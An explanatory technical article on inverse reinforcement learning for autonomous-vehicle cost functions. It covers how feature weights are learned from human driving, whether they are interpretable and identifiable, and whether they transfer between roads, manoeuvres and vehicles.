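# Interpretable features in learned cost functions for autonomous vehicles, and whether they transfer between driving scenarios

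## What a learned driving cost function is and why its features matter

In the software that plans an autonomous vehicle's movements, a cost function is a formula that gives each possible trajectory a number, where lower is better. A trajectory specifies where the car will be at each instant of the next few seconds. The formula uses features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as its speed, the smallest gap it leaves to the car ahead, or its total jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch). Each feature has a weight that sets how much it counts. Engineers can choose the weights themselves, or they can have an algorithm find weights under which recorded human driving looks like a good choice. A cost function with weights found from recordings is called a learned cost function. Many papers use the term reward function, which is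 a cost function with the sign reversed.

People who build learned cost functions hope that the weights will show which trade-offs the car will make, and that weights learned on one road will work on another. Both hopes depend on the features, which designers usually choose before learning starts. An algorithm can adjust the weight of each chosen feature, but it cannot account for a wet road if no feature measures wetness.

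### Scoring candidate trajectories

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) describes motion planning as commonly having two stages. A proposer generates several candidate trajectories, and a scoring mechanism picks one to drive. The self-driving company Aurora calls its version a "Proposer-Ranker". Another developer, Motional, puts a neural network in front of its generator and ranker and works from latent features, which are quantities that the network computes and that no designer gave a meaning.

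*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses a simple version of this process. It models human drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101, but its steps are the same as a planner's. For a car travelling at speed v, the generator considers target speeds from v − 5 to v + 5 metres per second, in steps of one metre per second. It combines each speed with up to three target lanes (the present lane and those to its left and right), giving at most 33 combinations. For each combination, it fits a smooth polynomial curve from the car's present state to the target over five seconds. A simulation then plays out the curve among the surrounding vehicles, which follow their recorded courses unless the gap in front of them becomes too small, when a standard car-following model makes them brake. The simulation yields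 each candidate's features, and the cost function turns them into one number. A planner would drive the first moments of the lowest-cost candidate, then repeat the process from the new position.

The cost function is therefore only one part of the car's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, and its role is to rank the candidates the generator produces. Two cars with identical cost weights can behave differently because one car's generator never proposes a lane change, or because they forecast the movements of neighbouring cars differently. Huang and colleagues use their function only to score generated candidates, and they leave open whether it would work as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error.

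### Why engineers learn the weights

The terms in a driving cost are fairly standard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts them into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. A safety term might be a penalty for collisions, or one that grows as the time to collision shrinks. Comfort terms usually measure acceleration and jerk. Most of the reviewed functions simply add the terms, which gives safety no priority over progress. Others multiply each term by a hand-tuned weight.

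Hand-tuning is hard because the terms have different units and conflict with each other. A review by Abouelazm and colleagues takes an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. Suppose, for illustration, that the function adds a penalty of 1 point for every second of delay and 100 points for a crash. Waiting more than 100 seconds then adds a larger penalty than crashing. Nobody intended that trade-off, but an engineer who checked the two numbers separately might find both reasonable. The review is about reinforcement learning, but it makes the same criticism of the objective functions in conventional planners.

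Drivers make these trade-offs routinely but cannot write them down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave driving as an example of such a task and proposed recovering the trade-offs from an expert's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the cost or reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The recorded human trajectories used as input are called demonstrations.

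Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, applied the idea to passenger comfort. People differ in how much acceleration they like, and tuning a planner by hand for each of them would be tedious and prone to error, so they proposed that the user drive the car for a while instead. Their features cover acceleration, jerk, deviation from a desired speed and from the lane centre, and distance to other vehicles. The cost is a weighted sum of these features, and the learning algorithm fits the weights to the user's driving. The car can then use the weights to compute trajectories in the same style for situations the user never demonstrated. This ability to generalize is the attraction of learning a cost instead of copying steering commands, but it also needs more evidence than any other part of the method.

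Engineers sometimes set parts of a cost function by hand instead of learning them from data. Aurora describes some requirements, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants and learns the rest from expert drivers. Huang and colleagues learned most of their weights but fixed the collision weight at a large penalty, because the model then matched human driving better.

### The linear cost and the maximum-entropy model

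A linear cost has the form

C = w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where f₁ to fₖ are the features of a trajectory and w₁ to wₖ their weights. To learn the weights, an algorithm needs some account of how costs lead to behaviour. The obvious account, that people always take the cheapest trajectory, runs into trouble at once. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many sets of weights make the same demonstrations optimal, including the set in which every weight is zero, since every trajectory is then equally cheap. Real drivers are also inconsistent, so there may be no useful set of weights under which everything they did was optimal.

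Maximum-entropy IRL replaces the strict rule with a probability. A trajectory becomes exponentially less likely the higher its cost:

P(trajectory) = exp(−C) / sum of exp(−C) over all the trajectories considered

Among all the probability distributions that reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, this one adds no further preference between trajectories, which is where its name comes from. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely. Zero weights would make every trajectory equally probable, so they can no longer explain a driver who keeps choosing the smooth ones.

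For example, a car approaching slower traffic might use a cost function with two features, discomfort and gap risk, with weights 1 and 2.

| Candidate | Discomfort | Gap risk | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brakes hard, keeps its distance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B: brakes gently, ends up close behind | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 |
| C: brakes late and hard, ends up close behind | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.09 |

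A planner with these weights would drive A. Suppose that the human in the recording chose B. The learning step should make B more probable, and the arithmetic for doing so is short. Averaged over the three candidates by their probabilities, the model expects a discomfort of 0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76 and a gap risk of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The human's trajectory had a discomfort of 0 and a gap risk of 1. The slope of the log-probability of the human's choice, with respect to each weight, is the expected feature minus the observed one:

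discomfort: 0.76 − 0 = +0.76
gap risk: 0.33 − 1 = −0.67

So the discomfort weight goes up and the risk weight goes down. The human accepted less discomfort and more risk than the model predicted, which suggests that this driver cares more about discomfort and less about risk than the current weights imply. Moving the weights by half the slope brings the discomfort weight to about 1.38 and the risk weight to about 1.67, and raises the probability of B from 0.24 to 0.39. Expected discomfort falls to 0.61 and expected gap risk rises to 0.48, both closer to what the human did. After a second step, again by half the slope, the weights are about 1.68 and 1.41, and B has the lowest cost of the candidates and a probability of 0.51.

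If the algorithm kept repeating the step on this one demonstration, the discomfort weight would grow without limit and the risk weight would eventually fall below zero, so the function would reward tailgating. With many demonstrations, updates in different directions balance out, and the algorithm stops where the expected features equal the average observed ones. Huang and colleagues also subtract a small penalty on the squared weights to discourage extreme values.

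Ziebart and colleagues report that Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner who matches the demonstrator's average features performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are, provided that the true reward is linear in those features. This condition is demanding, because the guarantee fails if the driver also cares about something outside the feature list. The guarantee also applies only to the conditions where the matching took place, so it does not cover other roads.

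The sum in the formula's denominator is hard to compute in practice because a car has infinitely many possible trajectories. Huang and colleagues instead sum over the 30 or so candidates they generate. According to them, Kuderer and colleagues computed the single best trajectory under the current weights and used its features in place of the average. Huang and colleagues consider that too strong an assumption for drivers who are often less than optimal.

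Their own shortcut also has a drawback, which they measured. They scored a model by the distance, after five seconds, between the human driver's actual position and the closest of the model's three most probable candidates. When surrounding cars reacted to the candidate, the average error was 1.57 metres on the training scenes and 2.07 on others. When the surrounding cars rigidly followed their recorded paths, the training error fell slightly, to 1.53, but the error on other scenes rose to 2.15. Their likely explanation is that cars which never yield turn some reasonable lane changes into simulated crashes, so the algorithm learns from a distorted set of alternatives. Learned weights thus depend on the trajectories the human is supposed to have rejected, as well as on the one the human drove.

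### Three senses of transparency

Huang and colleagues call a linear reward interpretable because its terms have explicit physical meanings. Other writers use the word for other properties, and a cost function can have one of these properties without the rest.

A feature is meaningful if it corresponds to something a person could in principle measure on the road. Longitudinal acceleration clearly qualifies. The front-risk feature of Huang and colleagues also qualifies, though less directly. It is e raised to minus the time headway, which is the number of seconds the car would need to reach the current position of the vehicle in front. The feature equals 0.37 at a headway of one second, 0.14 at two seconds and 0.05 at three seconds. It barely changes between three and six seconds, which a reader would not guess from the label "risk" alone.

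Weights are comparable if a person can tell from them which features matter more. Raw weights are often misleading. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.1 and ranges from 0 to 50, while another has a weight of 2 and ranges from 0 to 1. The second weight is twenty times larger, but its feature can add at most 2 to the cost, while the first can add up to 5. Expressing a distance in centimetres instead of metres would also make its weight a hundred times smaller without changing the car's behaviour.

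Huang and colleagues handle differences in units by dividing each feature by its largest value in the dataset, so that all features run from 0 to 1. This helps, but the maxima are specific to the dataset, so an engineer who takes the weights to a new city and rescales the features by that city's maxima has in effect changed the weights. Even a normalised weight shows only how much a feature could influence the choice. Its influence in a given scene depends on how much the feature differs between candidates. If the feature that runs from 0 to 50 lies between 30 and 32 for every candidate, it contributes a difference of 0.2 and will seldom decide anything. If it is the same for every candidate, it has no effect on the choice, and the learning algorithm can learn nothing about its weight from that scene.

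Ziebart and colleagues found a more readable solution for a different driving problem, choosing a route. They used over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn the costs of 22 route properties, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They then fixed the cost of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour and expressed the other costs, such as that of a hard left turn, as equivalent seconds of interstate driving. Each additional road segment, for example, adds 1.4 seconds whatever its length. A person can judge whether such a number is reasonable, but it is less clear what common unit to use when a planner weighs jerk against the risk of a crash.

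Predictable choices are the most demanding of the three, because a person who sees the scene and knows the cost function must be able to say which trajectory the car will take. Huang and colleagues describe a driver whose learned weights favour ride comfort. The lane to the left would have been faster, but the model gave a probability of 88 per cent to staying in the current lane, as the driver did. This choice is easy to explain afterwards, but predicting it would mean comparing some 30 candidate trajectories and forecasting how nearby vehicles would react to each. Replacing the recorded movements of nearby traffic with a forecasting model raised the average error from 2.07 to 2.32 metres, even though the learned weights stayed the same.

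The overall size of the weights also matters for prediction. Doubling both weights in the braking example, from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, leaves A as the lowest-cost candidate but raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.87. The planner's choice depends on the ratio between the weights, so scaling them together changes only how consistently the model predicts a human driver will choose low-cost candidates.

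### Five kinds of transfer

Transfer means using a learned cost function, with its weights unchanged, in conditions it was not learned in. The terms "generalisation" and "robustness" can refer to very different changes in conditions from one paper to another.

| Kind of transfer | What is different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings | Only the particular scenes | Lane changes on one motorway, tested on other lane changes there |
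| New place | The road, town or country | The same lane changes on a motorway elsewhere |
| New manoeuvre | The type of driving | Weights from car following, used for merging |
| New drivers or traffic | Whose driving it is, or how dense and assertive the traffic is | Weights from quiet afternoons, used in the rush hour |
| New vehicle or dynamics | How the vehicle responds to its controls | Weights from a car, used in a loaded lorry or on ice |

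Several things can change at once between driving scenarios. A car that moves to another country meets both new roads and new drivers, and researchers can't tell from a poor result alone which of them caused it. The test method also matters. An open-loop test only compares the planner's output with a recording, while in a closed-loop test the planner's actions change what happens next, so small errors can build up.

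The results of Huang and colleagues show why the labels are useful. They conclude that their learned functions are robust, since the average error rises only from 1.57 metres in training to 2.07 in testing. Each driver has personal weights. A car took 50 to 70 seconds to pass through the recorded stretch, and they cut each passage into 50 five-second pieces, trained on 35 chosen at random and tested on the other 15. Fifty pieces total 250 seconds, so the pieces must overlap heavily, and a test piece will nearly always share most of its seconds with a training piece. The test is therefore about the mildest form of transfer to new recordings, and it is open-loop.

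In a harder test, the same paper applies one general set of weights, learned from 150 trajectories of 20 vehicles, to the test scenes of 100 vehicles, at least 80 of which were not used in the learning. The error was 2.23 metres in training and 2.68 metres in testing. This shows transfer to new drivers, though on the same road and within the same quarter of an hour. The test error is still lower than the 4.50 metres from a pair of standard traffic models and the 4.99 metres from assuming that every car keeps its speed.

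Ziebart and colleagues tested their learned costs on taxi trips held back from training. The predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumes the fastest route. This is also transfer to new recordings, since the city and the drivers stayed the same, but the variety of destinations makes it a less trivial test than neighbouring pieces of one motorway drive. The clearest early example of transfer to changed dynamics comes from outside driving. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) report in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards learned by their method could still be used to train new policies after the environment had changed significantly, while earlier methods did much worse.

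### Two expectations about meaningful features

The argument that learned cost functions should transfer between scenarios goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated IRL in 2000. They call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a policy ties actions to situations, so even a small change in how the world responds can make it useless, while the preferences that produced it stay the same. For example, a program that copies how a driver brakes before a bend learns something about that bend, but a cost on lateral acceleration will make a planner slow down before any bend, and more for a tight one.

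On this view, a short list of meaningful features is a strength because the features capture the driver's reasons. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as more generalisable than copying actions because it concentrates on the key features of an expert's trajectories. A function with eight weights is also less able than a neural network to fit the quirks of a particular set of recordings. Huang and colleagues chose a linear reward partly because they thought a network, though more expressive, might generalise less well.

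A learned cost function may instead fail to transfer because its short list of features leaves something out. Huang and colleagues concede that hand-made features cannot fully represent what goes into human driving and that constant weights may not hold in the real world. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the best weights may vary with the context or manoeuvre, and that a function designed for one use, such as merging, tends to generalise poorly to others.

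Missing reasons can do this damage without leaving any trace in the training results. Suppose that drivers near a busy slip road leave long gaps because they expect other cars to merge, and that the cost function has a feature for the gap but none for merging traffic. The algorithm will fit the long gaps by raising the weight on gap risk, and the result will look excellent on that stretch of road. The feature is physically meaningful and its weight is easy to read, but the weight wrongly suggests that these drivers are especially nervous about the car in front. On a road without slip roads, a car using the same weights will leave long gaps for no reason.

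Even with a complete list of features, a learned cost function may not transfer to a different vehicle. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that more than one reward can explain the same optimal behaviour, and that these rewards may lead to different behaviour once actions have different effects. It proves that demonstrations from two experts acting under sufficiently different dynamics can be enough for transfer to any dynamics, and that a single expert is enough for small changes under certain conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates. Applied loosely to cars, these results give some hope that weights will transfer between two similar saloons, but much less that they will transfer from a saloon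 to a lorry.

The two expectations are compatible in many cases. If no feature measures one of the reasons for a driver's behaviour, the omission does little harm as long as that reason stays the same. For example, weights that include the effect of a slip road will still predict well beside that slip road. Predictions suffer when the unmeasured reason changes between learning and use. Nearly everything stays constant in new recordings from the same road, so good predictions there are consistent with both expectations and cannot show which is right. The expectations differ for a new manoeuvre or a new place, because many things that no feature measures change.

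## What demonstrations can reveal about feature weights

Even with a complete list of features, recordings of human driving may not determine the weights. Two sets of weights may fit the same recordings equally well but produce different trajectories on another road. A weight is identifiable if the available demonstrations can determine it. Whether a weight is identifiable depends partly on the model of the driver and partly on the alternatives the driver had in the recorded scenes.

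### Why many cost functions fit the same driving

If drivers always take the lowest-cost trajectory, weights of zero fit any recording, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change whether they fit. The maximum-entropy model removes both ambiguities because it also predicts how consistently a driver picks low-cost trajectories. Some versions of the model include a separate number for the driver's randomness, called the temperature. The recordings then determine only the ratio of the weights to the temperature, so an algorithm has to assume a value for one to estimate the other.

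*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) fits a linear cost to human driving and adopts maximum-entropy IRL partly because the method "can address the ambiguity of multiple solutions". It does resolve the ambiguities of zero weights and scale, but others remain.

Reward shaping gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step the potential of the state the car enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, the potentials in between cancel, leaving only the last state's potential minus the first's. (With discounting, where later steps count for less, the cancellation works in much the same way.) All candidate trajectories start in the same state, so if they also end in states with equal potential, shaping adds the same amount to each and cannot affect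 which one is chosen.

Suppose that every candidate brings a car from 20 metres per second to rest at a stop line, and that on a dry road the car loses speed in proportion to how hard and how long the driver presses the brake pedal. Every candidate then needs the same total pedal use. A penalty on pedal use would be pure shaping, with speed as the potential. It would raise all the costs equally, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether drivers dislike pressing the pedal. If there is a patch of ice before the line, braking on the ice takes more pedal use for the same loss of speed, so the penalty favours candidates that brake earlier and changes the car's behaviour.

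### The covariance argument

Shaping is a general problem in IRL. A linear cost has a simpler version of it, which an engineer can check directly from the features. In a scene where the human drove candidate d, the log-probability of that choice is

log P(d) = −w·f(d) − log Σ exp(−w·f(i))

with the sum running over all the candidates i. The slope with respect to each weight is the expected feature minus the observed one, as in the braking example of the previous section. (*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same result for rewards, with the sign reversed.) The learning algorithm climbs this slope until it reaches the top. How well the data determine the weights depends on how sharply the log-probability curves there. If it is flat in some direction, there is a whole ridge of equally good answers.

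The curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The observed features do not depend on the weights, so only the expected features matter. Raising the weight of feature k changes the probability of candidate i at the rate

dP(i)/dwₖ = P(i) × (E[fₖ] − fₖ(i))

where E means the average over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Candidates with more than the average amount of feature k become less likely. Multiplying by fⱼ(i) and adding up over the candidates gives

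dE[fⱼ]/dwₖ = E[fⱼ]E[fₖ] − E[fⱼfₖ] = −Cov(fⱼ, fₖ)

The curvature of the log-likelihood for a set of recordings is therefore minus the sum of the scenes' covariance matrices. Along any direction v in the space of weights, it is minus the sum of the variances of v·f among each scene's candidates. A scene contributes nothing if v·f has the same value for all its candidates. If this is true of every training scene, the log-likelihood is flat along v, because moving the weights in that direction changes all the costs within a scene by the same amount, which cancels when the model turns costs into probabilities.

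The braking example had three candidates with discomfort and gap risk of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At the starting weights of 1 and 2, discomfort has a variance of 0.185 and gap risk 0.223, with a covariance of −0.163. The variance is 0.082 for the sum of the two features and 0.733 for their difference. A recording of this scene therefore provides about nine times as much information about the difference between the weights as about their sum, so an engineer would need about nine times as many recordings to learn the sum equally well.

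If the candidate generator never produces the third trajectory, which brakes late and hard, the two remaining candidates both have features that add up to 1, so the variance of the sum is zero. Weights of (1, 2), (11, 12) and (−1, 0) then all predict the same choices, even though the last set rewards discomfort. Removing one rejected alternative has made the weights unidentifiable, even though the human driver behaved the same way.

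More data cannot help estimate the weights in a flat direction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for rewards linear in bounded features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. In this total, the error in each direction is multiplied by the curvature in that direction. The curvature in a flat direction is zero, so the theorem does not bound the error there. The result applies to a form of IRL that chooses the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best possible behaviour. The paper also shows that this method gives the same answer as maximum likelihood when each action has only one possible outcome.

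### Two features that always agree

Suppose a cost function has one feature for lateral acceleration, which passengers feel as a sideways push, and another for the path's curvature, or how sharply it bends. Lateral acceleration equals the speed squared times the curvature. If every candidate trajectory in the training scenes has the same speed, the two features are proportional, and an engineer can scale them so that they are always equal. If f is their common value, weights of (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give a cost of 4f, so they fit the recordings equally well.

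The car now comes to a junction where it can take a wide line quickly or a tight line slowly. In round numbers:

| Candidate | Lateral acceleration, sharpness | Cost with weights (1, 3) | Cost with weights (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide line, taken fast | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| B: tight line, taken slowly | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |

A planner with weights (1, 3) chooses A, and one with weights (3, 1) chooses B. As models of a human driver, the two cost functions assign A probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, respectively. More recordings at the old speed would not reveal this disagreement, because both cost functions make the same predictions at that speed. A low error on new recordings of the same kind is therefore no evidence that the learning algorithm has found the right weights.

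The software will still report a single answer. In a flat direction, the result depends only on the penalty that Huang and colleagues put on squared weights. This penalty selects (2, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all pairs that add up to 4. At the junction, these weights give A and B the same cost. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) instead penalises the absolute size of the weights. That penalty is the same for (1, 3) and (3, 1), since both add up to 4, so the answer may depend on where the optimiser started. A table of learned weights does not show this ambiguity unless it includes some measure of uncertainty.

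An engineer can look for flat directions before learning the weights, because these directions depend on the candidates' features and can be calculated with any weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets all the weights to zero, which makes the simulated expert act at random, and calculates once, at the start, which directions each environment can reveal.

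### Learning about crossing traffic from a motorway

A cost function for town driving needs a feature for the gap to crossing traffic. Suppose its designers scale this feature to be zero when no vehicle is crossing, and then fit the weights to motorway recordings. The feature is zero for every candidate trajectory in every scene, so the recordings contain no information about its weight. A penalty on squared weights will set that weight to zero.

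At a crossroads, a planner with this cost function would penalise pulling out in front of a lorry only through the other features. The recorded drivers never had to consider a gap to crossing traffic, so the weight on that feature is not evidence that human drivers don't mind small gaps. Ten thousand more hours of motorway driving would leave the weight just as uncertain.

Adding recordings from junctions would solve the problem if the candidates there differ in how close they come to crossing vehicles. Designers can also set the weight by hand, or replace the feature with a broader one, such as the time to collision with any vehicle in any direction. The broader feature varies on a motorway, so its weight can be identified. But designers are then assuming that a driver who accepts a two-second margin behind a car would accept the same margin in front of one coming from the side, and they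 cannot test that assumption with the motorway recordings.

Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, met a similar difficulty with small one-person electric vehicles. They recorded 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people, who talked as they rode side by side through office corridors. The drivers were nearly always at cruising speed, but the planner has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. They write that "a fit that never sees low-speed states leaves standing still unpriced". They therefore drew a quarter of their 900 training samples from moments when the vehicle was moving at less than 0.6 metres per second, which was possible only because the recordings contained some slow driving.

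The features also overlapped. The distance and bearing between the two vehicles already determine their relative position, so a feature for how far one is ahead of the other adds almost nothing, and its weight in the final configuration is zero. That zero does not mean that drivers didn't care about getting ahead of their partner, since the bearing feature covers it.

### What theory guarantees about transfer

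The covariance argument shows when recordings fail to determine a weight, but not how badly the car will then behave in other scenarios. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies this for changes in the transition law, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A learned reward counts as transferable if, in the new environment, its best policy comes within a chosen margin of the best achievable performance under the expert's true reward.

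Earlier work had shown that an expert in a single environment reveals the reward only up to shaping, and that two experts with the same reward in different environments can reveal it up to a constant if the two transition laws meet a certain algebraic condition. Those proofs assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. The paper gives a small counterexample for learners who know the policies only approximately. There are two states, and the expert wants to be in one of them, but in both training environments the expert's actions have almost no effect on which state comes next. The opposite reward, under which the expert wants to be in the other state, therefore explains the behaviour nearly as well, even though the algebraic condition holds. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the opposite reward does very badly.

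The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ, which measures how different the training environments are in the shaping terms they hide. With two experts, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ/2))

where ε̂ is how far the experts fall short of the best behaviour under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants of the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. For a single expert there is a bound too, but it contains a term that grows with the difference between the old and new environments and does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate.

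The constants in the bounds can be very large. For the usual entropy model, one factor in the two-expert bound is e raised to 2RH/τ, where R is the largest reward for a step, H is the effective number of steps the expert looks ahead and τ is the temperature. If R equals τ and the expert looks ten steps ahead, this factor alone is about 485 million. The bounds describe the worst case, and the paper leaves open how far they can be improved. For now, they support only the qualitative conclusion that variety among the training environments matters. This agrees with a test on a simulated grid, in which the experts moved through a north wind or an east wind. The learned rewards transferred better to a south wind when the training winds were strong enough to make the two environments clearly different. The paper introduces its question with the example of reusing a reward learned from one car in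 one city for another car in another city, but it has no driving experiment.

Demonstrations leave less ambiguity about a linear cost with eight features than about a reward that can take any value for every combination of state and action, because most shaping terms are not combinations of those eight features. This advantage of a short feature list depends on the expert's true reward being a combination of the same features.

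*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a linear reward with known features. Its learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to add the most information about poorly known weights. The bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is a bias from directions in weight space about which none of the training environments provides information, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot remove it. A cost function for town driving learned entirely from motorway demonstrations would have this kind of bias.

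The paper's experiments test transfer to new dynamics in small simulated worlds. In a set of 100 random mazes, actively choosing the environments (without the initial round) matched the results of cycling through the mazes with 20 demonstrations instead of 100. The learner often chose mazes whose goals were out of reach. In these mazes the expert has nothing to gain and moves at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.

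Another experiment used ten randomly generated environments of uneven variety and tested the results on 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the worst-case loss was 0.126 with active choice, 0.196 with cycling and 0.244 for IRL in a single environment. Copying the expert's actions from a single environment gave 0.200, so IRL from one environment transferred worse than plain imitation, contrary to the usual argument for learning rewards. However, the features in this experiment only labelled states and actions, so IRL had no meaningful features to help it generalise.

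### Choosing one reward among many

Even without further demonstrations, a planner needs a single cost function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Some take any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others pick the policy with the best worst-case performance across those rewards, which can make the policy very cautious. A third group picks the policy that performs best on average across them.

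Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average, which they note is easy to use. A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that does best on average over many rewards is also the best policy for their average, or centroid. The average depends on which rewards are included. The obvious choice, all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some expert behaviours over others before the learner has seen any data, so they construct a set that treats all the relevant behaviours equally and derive a formula for its centroid.

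For an expert who always does the same thing in a given state, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a maximum-entropy expert, it is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. In both cases, planning with the centroid means repeating the expert's actions as often as possible. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, the new environment reversed the effect of every movement command, and the resulting policies still favored the commands the expert had given.

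If the reward could be any function that fits the data, averaging reduces IRL to something close to imitation. A car using such a reward would brake where the human braked, whatever the reason. A learned cost extends beyond the recorded situations because designers restrict it to particular features, such as lateral acceleration or headway. Averaging also doesn't resolve the ambiguity between two features that always have the same value. The average of all non-negative pairs of weights that add up to 4 is (2, 2), the same compromise that the squared penalty produces.

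### Where real traffic departs from the theorems

The two-environment results assume that the experts share one reward. Recorded drivers differ in their preferred speed and how much risk they accept, which is why Huang and colleagues gave each driver personal weights. If drivers in a second city leave longer gaps, the learner cannot separate the effect of different preferences from that of different conditions when the data from both cities are combined as if they came from one expert.

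The theorems also assume that the learner knows, or can simulate, what each action leads to, which in traffic includes other people's reactions. Morales and Ferreri avoid part of this problem by scoring each candidate against the partner vehicle's recorded movement instead of a forecast, which keeps forecasting errors out of the weights. However, their calculation leaves out how the partner would have reacted to manoeuvres the driver did not make.

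*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also requires that every policy reaches every state with at least some minimum probability. Traffic recordings contain very few near-crashes, the states where the weights on safety features matter most. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drops this requirement but assumes that the features and the temperature are known. Both papers allow for somewhat suboptimal experts, which adds an extra error. Neither covers a driver who brakes for something that no feature measures. Active selection also requires an expert who will demonstrate on request, which is feasible in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions but not with existing recordings.

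The covariance argument does not depend on these assumptions, because it concerns the formula that the algorithm maximises rather than the drivers' real motives. Any team that fits a linear cost to a finite set of candidates can calculate the covariances. If a feature has zero variance, the recordings did not determine its weight. A weight can still be wrong when the variance is high, because a missing feature can distort it.

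### Learning limits instead of weights

Some of what drivers have in common may be easier to describe as limits. Drivers turning left and right have different goals, but both keep a certain distance from other cars. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to learn the shared limits without knowing what each demonstrator wanted. Each limit requires the expected total of some combination of features over a trip to stay below a threshold.

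They first show why ordinary IRL is unsuitable. The best behaviour under a limit sometimes has to be random. For example, a driver might take a fast but risky route on some trips and a slow one on others, so that the average risk stays just inside the limit. A reward without a limit always has a best policy with no randomness, and that policy may take the risky route every time. One shared penalty cannot always replace the limit either, because a penalty that keeps a hurried driver within the limit may be so large that a relaxed driver takes none of the risk the limit allows.

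CoCoRL, a method by Lindner and colleagues, averages the features of each demonstrator's trajectories. Suppose one safe driver has averages of 0.2 for speeding and 0.6 for closeness to other cars, and another has 0.6 and 0.2. If both drivers stay within a limit that is linear in the features, so does a policy with averages of 0.4 and 0.4, which lies halfway between them. CoCoRL accepts every mixture of the demonstrators' averages and rejects everything else. It would reject a policy with averages of 0.1 and 0.1, even though that looks safer, because the policy might break a limit that both drivers respect, such as a minimum speed. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

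CoCoRL also handles missing evidence differently from a fitted cost. If the gap to crossing traffic never varied among the demonstrations, IRL cannot determine its weight and a penalty then sets it to zero, so the planner ignores the gap. CoCoRL instead constructs a set containing only policies with the same value of that feature as the demonstrators. At a crossroads, this set may contain no usable policy, which is inconvenient but safer than ignoring the gap.

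The guarantee requires all the demonstrations to be safe, the features to be known and the limits to be linear in those features. It applies to averages over trips, so a single trip can still exceed a limit. When the averages are estimated from data, the theorem gives a number of trajectories sufficient to make violations above a small tolerance unlikely. For ten features, three limits, 200 demonstrators, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerated violation of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 47,000 trajectories from each demonstrator, far more than any ordinary traffic dataset has for one driver.

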